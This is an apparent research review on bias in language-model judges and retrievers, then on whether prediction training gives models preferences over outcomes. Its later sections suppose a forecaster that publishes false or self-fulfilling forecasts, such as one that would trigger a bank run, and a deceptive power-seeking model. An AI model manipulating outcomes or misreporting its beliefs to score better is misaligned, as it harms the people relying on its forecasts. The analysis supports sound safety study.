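They average this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. As in Awuni and colleagues' study, the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes.

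The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o against Gemini and 16.4% for Llama against Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o against Llama. Students based on Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar text, in which case neither would favor its own student much over the other's.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then changed how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

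| Judge's relation to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself a student of the judge, same requests | 19.3% |
| Source was itself a student of the judge, new requests | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging text from GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most striking because a student's student had never trained on the judge's own text, but the judge favored it almost as much. The drop in the last two rows shows that models also have their own preferences, which related models only partly share. This fits the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found.

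The judges didn't seem to recognize their students' writing. When Li and colleagues showed them two texts and asked which came from their student, the judges were right 29.8% to 52.0% of the time. The answers did contain identifying cues, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

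These results don't conflict with the missing premium in the product data. When a model's text is compared with a human's, any feature that all models' texts share can determine which one a judge prefers. Two texts from copies of the same base model both have those features, so only the differences between the teachers can affect the choice. The experiment varied the writers but not the judges, so it can't show how the judges got their preferences.

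### Newer models and the choice of baseline

Recent models also show a large shared preference for certain models' text and a smaller, uneven preference for their own. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of the models scored every letter from 1 to 10. The scoring models largely agreed about which model had written the best letter for a candidate (an average rank correlation of 0.63). All of them gave lower scores to letters from the two models small enough to run on a laptop.

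When the judges also saw the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own 0.14 points above. But the nine judges together favored those two writers by 0.10 and 0.12 points, respectively. Subtracting this shared preference leaves a self-preference of about 0.12 points for DeepSeek and 0.02 for Gemini. Pagan and colleagues trace both the judges' shared ranking and the self-preference to measurable features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement. They found little sign of a "writer fingerprint" beyond these features. The study had no human-written letters, so it can't show whether judges prefer model text over human text.

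Whether a study finds self-preference therefore depends partly on its baseline. Two 2026 papers compared judges with other judges, which cancels out any bias they all share. *M-GATE* found that three judges favored models from their own companies by only 0.025 points on a five-point scale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no significant family preference after subtracting the average effect of judges from other families.

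Comparing a judge with people has the opposite problem, because it counts a preference that models share as self-preference. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions at least 41 points more often than people did, but the other four models liked them about as much, so the gap doesn't show extreme self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues' score for GPT-4 also uses human votes as its standard, so it can't separate self-preference from a shared preference.

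A shared preference suggests a common cause. Models learn from overlapping text, some of it written by other models, and developers use similar methods to turn them into assistants. They could therefore develop the same preferences and writing style even if no model responds to its own authorship. Search models that only rank passages also tend to put model-written ones first, though they don't write text themselves. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' study had gone through both prediction training and post-training, so the study can't show which of the two produced the shared preference.

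## Does the preference for predictable text come from prediction training?

A judge's preference for predictable text could come from any of three parts of its training. The most obvious is prediction training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it reads. The second is post-training on human ratings, because the raters may favor predictable text themselves and the model could learn to do the same. The third is other supervised data, such as example answers, or labels that mark which passages answer a search query. If the good examples in that data happen to be more predictable than the bad ones, a model can learn to treat predictability as a sign of quality.

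If prediction training were enough to produce the preference, base models should already favor predictable text, and so should the models built from them. If later training is the source, the preference should appear or change at that stage, and different training data should have different effects. The evidence so far fits later training better, but most of it comes from search models, and the one study that followed models used as judges from base model to finished assistant was small.

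### Counting to 30

Prediction training affects how models perform even on tasks unrelated to prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in a list. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 letters, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 appears much more often in text.

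Large numbers also tend to be rarer than small ones, and long lists may be harder to count, so McCoy and colleagues needed to separate a number's frequency from its size. They picked numbers at least twice as common as the two numbers on each side, and compared accuracy on each one with accuracy on its four neighbors. The four neighbors average to the common number, so the lists were equally long on average. Both models were much more accurate when the answer was the common number.

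Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When it made a mistake, it often replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, such as changing "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation, in which a model's output depends on how well an answer fits the input and how likely that answer is in general. The general likelihood has more influence when the model is unsure how to do the task.

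These results are weak evidence about language models used as judges. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both gone through post-training, and McCoy and colleagues could only conjecture that prediction training matters more because it is much longer. The experiments also measured errors in text the models wrote, while a judge compares existing texts.

Reasoning also reduces the errors. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still decoded ciphers better when the answer was likely text, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 92%. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models answered five letter-counting questions correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with extensive reasoning. That test didn't compare common and rare answers, but 99.3% accuracy leaves little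 room for a difference.

### The perplexity trap

The strongest argument that the preference comes from prediction training is based on search. Many search systems use a *dense retriever*, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings and ranks passages by how well their embeddings match the query's. Developers usually start with a model such as BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words, and then train it to match queries with relevant passages. Many of these retrievers have *source bias*, meaning they rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning.

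In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that retrievers favor these passages because of their low perplexity. They had a small Llama 2 model rewrite human-written documents at several temperatures. The documents it rewrote at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, measured with BERT, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. In all three document collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8.

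This experiment comes closer to changing perplexity alone than most studies of judges do. But temperature can also change things like word choice and level of detail. People checked only 20 documents per temperature in each collection. A correlation between averages can also be strong even when perplexity has little influence on the score of any one document.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a method called two-stage regression, which is meant to remove the effect of differences in meaning:

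perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder

relevance score = β₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder

Source is 1 for a model-written document and 0 for a human-written one. The first stage predicts each document's perplexity from its source alone. The second stage estimates how the relevance score changes with this predicted perplexity, and β₂ should be negative if low perplexity raises the score.

Across six retrievers and three collections, β₂ was negative in 16 of 18 estimates and significantly so in 10. Five of those 10 were on a general web search collection, four on a collection about COVID-19 and only one on a collection of scientific papers. Neither of the two positive estimates was significant.

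Wang and colleagues assume that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity, and their method works only if this is true. Because source has only two values, β₂ is the average difference in score between model and human documents, divided by their average difference in perplexity. Suppose the model-written documents score 0.6 higher and have a perplexity 20 points lower. Then β₂ is 0.6 / (−20), or −0.03. It would also be −0.03 if the retriever ignored perplexity and scored the model's documents 0.6 higher because they were shorter, so the regression can't show that the perplexity gap caused the bias.

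The assumption is also doubtful for data of this kind. In two similar collections, Llama 2's rewrites were shorter than the original passages, by an average of 5% in the one about scientific claims and 13% in the one of general questions. Model-written passages also tend to use rarer, more specific words. Either difference could affect a retriever's scores directly.

Wang and colleagues then used β₂ to correct the rankings:

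corrected score = relevance score − β₂ × perplexity

The correction reduced or reversed source bias in every case tested on the three collections. However, it lowers the scores of low-perplexity documents relative to others, so it will disadvantage model-written text whatever caused the bias. On the scientific papers, it greatly overcorrected. ANCE had almost no bias there before the correction (−1.57, where negative values favor model-written text) and a strong bias toward human text after it (+26.26).

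### Why prediction and search might overlap

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why prediction training might cause source bias. They compare two losses for a document: its surprise, from prediction training, and the negative of its match with the query, from search training. A gradient describes how a loss changes when the document's embedding changes slightly. Under three conditions, they derive this relationship for each token:

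gradient of the search loss = K × gradient of the prediction loss, with K > 0

If this holds, a small change to the embedding that makes every token more predictable also raises the document's relevance score. A retriever would then favor predictable documents even if nobody had trained it to.

The first condition is that the average embedding of a relevant document points in exactly the same direction as the query's embedding. The second is that the table of weights that turns embeddings back into words has rows that are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The third is that a document's original words can still be recovered from its embedding after search training. A simpler step also replaces a standard one in the model.

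The third condition is the hardest to accept. Taken literally, it means the model recovers every word of every document perfectly, so all documents would be equally predictable, with zero surprise. The condition can therefore hold only approximately, and the derivation doesn't show how close the approximation must be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover every kind of retriever and that they can't check the second condition directly.

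More broadly, the derivation doesn't depend on which documents the retriever trained on. If it were the main explanation, changing those documents shouldn't reverse the bias.

### Bias before and after search training

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports such reversals. Earlier studies had tested only finished retrievers, nearly all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages labeled as relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers before and after this training, on collections that contained both a human and a Llama 2 version of each passage.

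Their measure compares how often the right passage came first in its human version (H) and in its model version (M):

bias = 100 × (H − M) / average of H and M

Positive values favor human text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum, but the reported values match dividing by the average.) SciFact is a collection about scientific claims, and NQ320K is based on ordinary questions.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
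|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before MS MARCO training, the retrievers favored human text in four of the eight cases and model text in the other four. Afterwards, they favored model text in seven. The clearest example is Contriever on SciFact. Before training, it ranked the human version at the top for 27.7% of queries and the model version for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. SciFact has only 300 test queries, so these gaps amount to about 15 and 21 queries, but Contriever's preference also reversed on NQ320K, which has 7,830 queries.

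Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings toward model-written text, but in three of the eight cases in their table, the bias moved toward human text. Some of the training runs also seem to have damaged the retrievers. On SciFact, the share of queries for which one AugTriever model ranked the human version first fell from 24.7% to 3.0% after training, and the share for the model-written version fell from 22.7% to 6.3%. The result for Contriever is more reliable because Xion and Nejdl used a publicly available trained version that still worked well.

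Contriever's bias depended heavily on its training documents. Its bias on NQ320K was +96.4 after training on the human version of the collection and −49.7 after training on Llama 2's version. The starting model was the same both times, so its prediction training can't explain the difference. The retriever apparently learned to favor the style of the passages its training data marked as correct.

Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They reconnected each retriever to the part of BERT that predicts words, so that they could compute perplexity with the retriever itself. If retrievers reward low perplexity, the more predictable version of a text should get the higher relevance score in clearly more than 50% of pairs. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after. The rates for E5 and for the other collection were also near or below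 50%.

This is a serious problem for the perplexity explanation but doesn't disprove it. BERT's word-predicting part was never trained with the changed retriever, so the perplexities may be unreliable. The test also covered only E5 and Contriever, and Wang and colleagues found a significant effect for Contriever on just one collection. Finally, the "before" versions weren't trained only on prediction, since their developers had already trained them to match related pieces of text without human labels.

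### What relevance labels teach

In a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent effect of search training and a possible reason for it. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Their score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the model-written share, with more weight given to higher positions. It runs from −1 (all model-written) to +1 (all human-written).

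Five of the retrievers had trained mainly on relevance labels, and they favored model-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, though a few of these results weren't statistically significant. Three retrievers trained without such labels favored human text in 26 of 42 combinations. Huang and colleagues then trained those three on MS MARCO. Scores moved toward model-written text in 34 of the 42 combinations, and 38 combinations ended up with negative scores, which favor model-written text. On the MS MARCO collection itself, SimCSE's score fell from +0.384 to −0.053.

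Huang and colleagues think that retrievers learn the bias from the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, the passages labeled as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Model-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore improve its training score by learning to favor these traits, and it will then give high scores to model-written passages because they share them.

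Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing which wrong answers the retriever saw in training. In one version, the wrong answers were passages labeled as relevant to other queries, so right and wrong answers came from the same pool and style was little help in telling them apart. The average score was −0.023, compared with −0.109 when all the wrong answers came from the rest of the collection. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the first version also produced a less accurate retriever, and they acknowledge that changing the wrong answers also changes how hard the task is.

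Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. Retrievers trained on relevance labels still preferred the model-written passages after the researchers lengthened them so that they were no longer the shorter ones.

Perplexity by itself also accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in these retrievers' scores. Its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033 across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. Most of the variation comes from whether a document is relevant, but a small advantage can still decide which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher. The retrievers may still be responding to a broader style that low perplexity only partly captures. Huang and colleagues found support for this in the embeddings, where the average difference between model and human versions pointed partly in the same direction as the average difference between relevant and irrelevant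 passages. Removing the model-human direction from the embeddings cut ANCE's average bias on five collections to 10% of its original size, and that of four other retrievers to between 48% and 67%.

Prediction training may still contribute. A model that has learned to predict words probably represents how predictable a passage is, and relevance labels could then teach it to prefer predictable passages.

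### Base models as judges

Evidence from retrievers applies only imperfectly to judges, because most retrievers were trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied the question more directly by having base models judge stories and then repeating the test at each stage of post-training.

They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters. The first was OLMo-2, with the base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on ranked pairs of answers, and a final version trained on tasks with checkable answers. The second was the Mistral base model and two stages of Zephyr built on it, one trained on examples and one on ranked pairs. Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the *other* family, so self-preference could not affect the results.

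For each judge they fitted this equation to the probability that it picks story x over story y:

P(pick x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed. These are the slopes when the question was which story is better:

| Judge | Slope b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
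| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2, example answers | −0.048 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| OLMo-2, ranked pairs | −0.064 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Mistral base | +0.024 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Zephyr, example answers | +0.023 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Zephyr, ranked pairs | +0.076 | −0.03 to +0.20 |

The OLMo-2 base model slightly prefers predictable stories. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, which gives the more predictable one an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points. The Mistral base model shows no such preference. If prediction training alone produced this preference, both models should have it. However, the two models judged different stories, which may account for part of the difference.

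Even OLMo-2's lean toward predictable stories may not be a bias. In a small follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the predictable one in six. A judge that picks predictable stories because they make more sense isn't overrating them. The main test also paired stories from different training stages, and later stages produced more predictable stories. When the researchers controlled for stage, the base model's slope shrank to −0.032 and the final model's changed from −0.069 to +0.011. They therefore report no growth in a preference for predictable stories, but don't claim that these judges prefer either kind.

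Post-training had a much clearer effect on the models' writing. The researchers used each family's base model to measure how surprising the other family's stories were. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than those from the OLMo-2 base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. Almost all of the drop came from training on example answers, before any training on ranked pairs. But when they used a family's own final model for the measurement, the family's stories became still less surprising after training on ranked pairs.

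The judges' preferences could have changed by more than the table suggests, because ten prompts can't rule out a moderate change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated upper bounds on how far each trained judge might have moved toward predictable stories compared with its base model. The largest was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's original preference for predictable stories was also about 2.7 points, so post-training could have doubled it without the study detecting the change.

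Post-training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more *creative*, both base models nearly always preferred an intact story to the same words in random order, but none of the post-trained versions did so reliably. The Zephyr version trained on example answers picked the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". On this question, the post-trained judges also gave more weight to length than their base models did. Researchers who compare judges before and after post-training could easily mistake changes like these for a new preference for predictable text.

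It is unclear whether the results apply to larger models or to other kinds of text. A length limit cut off many stories in the middle. The prompt also mistakenly asked for the "more better" response, although two judges still recognized intact stories with a corrected prompt. The main limitation is that nobody has run this test on models close in size to the commercial judges with the largest biases.

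### Human raters and typical text

Preference data is the remaining suspect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a *typicality bias*, meaning that they favor text a base model finds likely even when it is no better. They cite psychological research showing that people like things that are familiar or easy to process. In post-training, developers often use human ratings to build a reward, a score that the model then learns to increase. Zhang and colleagues write this reward as:

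reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise

Here α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters judge text only by its quality. If it is positive, they also give a bonus to likely text.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more likely response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5.

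As in many studies of judges, part of this effect may reflect good judgment, because the more predictable of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organized.

Zhang and colleagues then show what such a reward does to a model. Post-training typically raises the reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible result of this trade-off has a known form:

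trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The reward contains α × log(base probability), and dividing that by β and taking the exponential gives the base probability raised to the power α/β. Combining the two factors gives:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1, and the trained model concentrates on text that was already likely. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 2. Squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling the squares to sum to one gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely joke becomes even more likely, although it is no funnier than the others. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect.

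The formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because it uses the probability of a whole response, while the estimates of α come from log probability per token. With a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a γ of 6.7, which is extreme. But if raters reward the average log probability per token, the effect on a response of 100 tokens is a hundred times weaker, and γ is only about 1.06. Typicality bias might then greatly reduce the variety of a model's one-line jokes but barely affect its long essays.

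Human preferences also can't be the only reason models write more predictably after post-training. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's models, most of the drop in surprise for an outside reader came before the training on ranked pairs. Training on example answers doesn't always have this effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on human survey answers. Three of the models initially gave much less varied answers than people did, but with enough examples all four came close to human variety. So whether this kind of training narrows a model's writing depends on the model and the examples.

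Human typicality bias alone also doesn't explain why model judges favor predictable text more than people do. A judge that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would favor predictable text exactly as much as the raters do, so it would have no familiarity bias. Yet GPT-4's scores for summaries followed perplexity more closely than experts' scores did, and the models in Laurito and colleagues' study chose model-written product descriptions much more often than people did. Typicality bias could explain these results if the judges exaggerated what they had learned, or if the people who rated the training data liked typical text more than the people in the studies did.

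Typicality bias could still increase self-preference indirectly. If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, a judge that already prefers predictable text, for whatever reason, will favor that model's answers more, even if the judge's standards haven't changed.

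## Can prediction training give a model preferences over outcomes?

A model that favors predictable text when it judges writing might also favor predictable outcomes. It could steer conversations toward clichés, or publish forecasts that bring about the events they describe. Whether prediction training encourages this depends on whether the model's outputs can change the text it later has to predict. In ordinary pretraining they can't, which is the main argument that such training gives a model no preferences over outcomes.

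### The fixed-text argument

During pretraining, the model receives the true next word regardless of what it predicted. If the training text is "The bank stayed open" and the model predicted "closed", its loss goes up, but the rest of the text stays the same. Since a prediction can't make later text easier to predict, training never rewards the model for predictions aimed at doing so.

The same point can be made with a formula. Let P(x) be the share of the training data made up of text x, and let loss(x) be the model's surprise on that text:

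average loss = Σ P(x) × loss(x)

If a small change to the model's weights could affect both the losses and the data, the average loss would change in two ways:

change in average loss = Σ P(x) × [change in loss(x)] + Σ [change in P(x)] × loss(x)

A model's average loss can change through an accuracy term, which covers better or worse predictions of the same text, and an influence term, which covers changes in which text the model gets. For example, if half the data is easy text with a loss of 1 nat and half is hard text with a loss of 3, the average loss is 2. A model that could raise the share of easy text to 60% would lower its average loss to 1.8 without predicting any text better.

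On a fixed corpus, the model doesn't affect P(x), so the influence term is zero and training adjusts the weights using only the accuracy term.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds on a similar picture and discusses how people might safely use a very capable language model that only predicts. It assumes the model is *myopic*, meaning it makes each output the best available prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting the behavior of an agent that would.

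The argument covers only pretraining. When a trained model generates text, each token becomes part of its input, so its outputs affect how predictable the later text is. But a base model's weights were never adjusted on text produced this way.

Pretraining doesn't make a model's internal computation perfectly myopic. The model can reuse what it computes at one token when it predicts later tokens, so training also adjusts those computations to help with the later predictions. A model might therefore give up a little accuracy on the next word to compute something useful for the next paragraph. This changes what the model has computed by the time it reaches that paragraph, but it doesn't change the training text.

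### What the argument leaves open

People who make the fixed-text argument usually concede that training incentives don't strictly limit what a model computes. Two models could make identical predictions on the whole corpus for different reasons. One reports its best prediction. The other aims to keep its long-run surprise low, and reports its best prediction because nothing else would help while the text is fixed. Their losses are the same, so the training data can't favor either one. They would behave differently only once their outputs had consequences.

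Hubinger and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They list several things a large language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that minimizes its loss, an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They think a plain predictive model is a plausible description of current language models. They are also more hopeful about training a model to really aim at prediction than at most other goals, because prediction is a simple objective.

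Simplicity is a reasonable but inconclusive argument against such preferences. A goal about the future needs extra machinery, such as a way to work out what each output would cause, and this machinery doesn't reduce the training loss on a fixed corpus. But a model that predicts human writing has to predict people who plan, so it may already contain much of the machinery. The fixed-text argument therefore removes the most obvious reason to expect a preference for predictable outcomes, but doesn't rule one out. If a model did acquire goals by accident, there is no particular reason to expect them to be about predictability.

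### When a forecast changes the event

The conclusion changes if the forecaster's output can affect what it forecasts. In a parable well known in AI safety, a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic is built to be as accurate as possible. People act on its forecasts, so if it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy them and they rise. Some of its forecasts are therefore accurate only because it made them, and a machine that searched for the most accurate forecast might learn to exploit this, even though nobody asked it to influence anything.

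*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory for forecasts that can affect the events they predict. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast can't affect the event, reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The loss used to train language models is a strictly proper scoring rule with the sign reversed. Let p be the forecast probability of an event and f(p) the event's actual probability once the forecast is published. A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p.

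With squared error as the score, the expected error splits into two parts:

expected error = (p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first part is the gap between the forecast and the truth. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when it is certain.

Suppose that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both self-fulfilling. Each matches the probability it brings about, so the first part of the score is zero for both. The second part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9. A forecaster that picks the forecast with the best score will therefore announce 0.9 and make the event much more likely, which is a preference over outcomes in the full sense. The loss used for language models ranks the two forecasts the same way, with expected surprise of 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 0.33 for 0.9.

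A model can choose between self-fulfilling forecasts only if its forecasts strongly affect the event. For 0.5 and 0.9 both to be self-fulfilling, raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 must raise the event's probability by the same amount. If the probability always changes by less than the forecast does, only one forecast is self-fulfilling.

### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

Even with only one self-fulfilling forecast, a forecaster may get a better score by announcing something else. Say that the chance of a concert selling out is 30 points plus half of whatever the published forecast is:

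f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5 × p

If a concert's chance of selling out is 0.3 plus half the forecast probability, the only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces that the concert is certain to sell out, the actual chance rises to 0.8. The forecast is then wrong by 20 percentage points, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. But the outcome is more predictable, so its variance contributes only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total is 0.20, so the false forecast has the lower expected error.

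This is consistent with the definition of a proper scoring rule, which only guarantees that honest forecasts have the best expected score when the event's probability is fixed. Here the probability depends on the forecast, so a forecaster can score better with a slightly dishonest forecast if it makes the event easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the setting with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is:

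f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the probability of a bank run are self-fulfilling, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If the AI can make only honest forecasts, it has no reason to prefer a probably safe bank to a probably doomed one, because 0.1 and 0.9 have the same error. If it can choose any forecast, it gets the lowest expected error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%. The best forecast at the safe end is about 0.03, with an error of 0.078. An AI that cared only about this score would therefore probably cause a bank run.

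Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-fulfilling forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, and more than 0.138 away in a quarter of cases.

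This matters more when the forecaster has more influence. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, their results imply that the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most half the event's sensitivity to the forecast. If the event's probability moves one percentage point for every ten-point change in the forecast, the error can't exceed five points. The theory assumes the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, which real forecasters rarely do.

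### Can a better scoring rule fix the problem?

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to self-fulfilling as we like. But the rule has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. This limit applies to a language model whenever its predictions affect the text, because it chooses among many thousands of possible tokens. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown, for a simpler model of yes-or-no forecasts, that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules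 that avoids this.

Sometimes there is no honest forecast to reward, because announcing any forecast makes it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it there are many, so high and low forecasts both turn out wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one for what happens with distancing and one for what happens without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, each of these has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces.

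Yet Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail with such conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which policy people choose even though it can't change what happens under each one. For example, if one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 10%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast, honest forecasts lead to the better treatment and an expected squared error of 0.24. If the forecaster instead falsely gives the better treatment a 0% chance of working and honestly gives the worse one 10%, the doctor picks the worse one and the expected error falls to 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the better treatment. They identify two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision maker, and the other scores the forecast with an unbiased estimate of its distance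 from the true distribution.

### Training on live data

So far we have assumed that the forecaster searches for the best score. Training may not produce such a forecaster, and training on live data isn't enough by itself to ensure that it does.

Consider a model that publishes a forecast, sees what happens, and adjusts itself to predict that outcome better. Its forecasts do affect the data. But an ordinary training step takes the outcome as given and asks only how a different forecast would have scored on that same outcome. It doesn't ask how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. For squared error, the full effect of raising the forecast slightly is:

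change in expected error = 2 × (p − f(p)) + f′(p) × (1 − 2p)

Here f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast. The first part is the accuracy term again, and the second is the influence term. In the concert example, f′(p) is 0.5. At the honest forecast of 0.6, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so raising the forecast would lower the expected error. Ordinary training steps omit the influence term, so on average they don't move the forecast away from 0.6.

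Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training can settle on self-fulfilling forecasts. In the simplest version, the developer repeatedly retrains the model to match what happened after its last forecast. If the model's first forecast gives the concert a probability of 1 of selling out, the actual probability is 0.8, so the next forecast is 0.8. The actual probability is then 0.7, then 0.65, and the forecasts approach 0.6. At 0.6, the forecast matches the actual probability, but the first forecast had a better expected score.

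Its forecasts can still have large effects. In the bank example, a model that starts just below 0.6 will drift down to 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 will drift up to 0.9. The model isn't choosing between a safe bank and a failing one, because where it ends up depends on where it started, not on which result is easier to predict. This is safer than a deliberate choice in one respect, since the process doesn't search for ways to make the world predictable, but the forecasts could still cause the bank to fail.

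The fixed-text argument therefore also applies to newer language models, which train partly on web pages that older models wrote or influenced. If the developer treats those pages as given and trains on them in the usual way, the influence term is still missing from every training step.

### Training that rewards influence

Some other methods do supply the influence term. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied how this can happen by accident. They call an incentive *hidden* when influencing the data would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. Their experiments show that adding a second layer of training can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the developer keeps the same performance measure.

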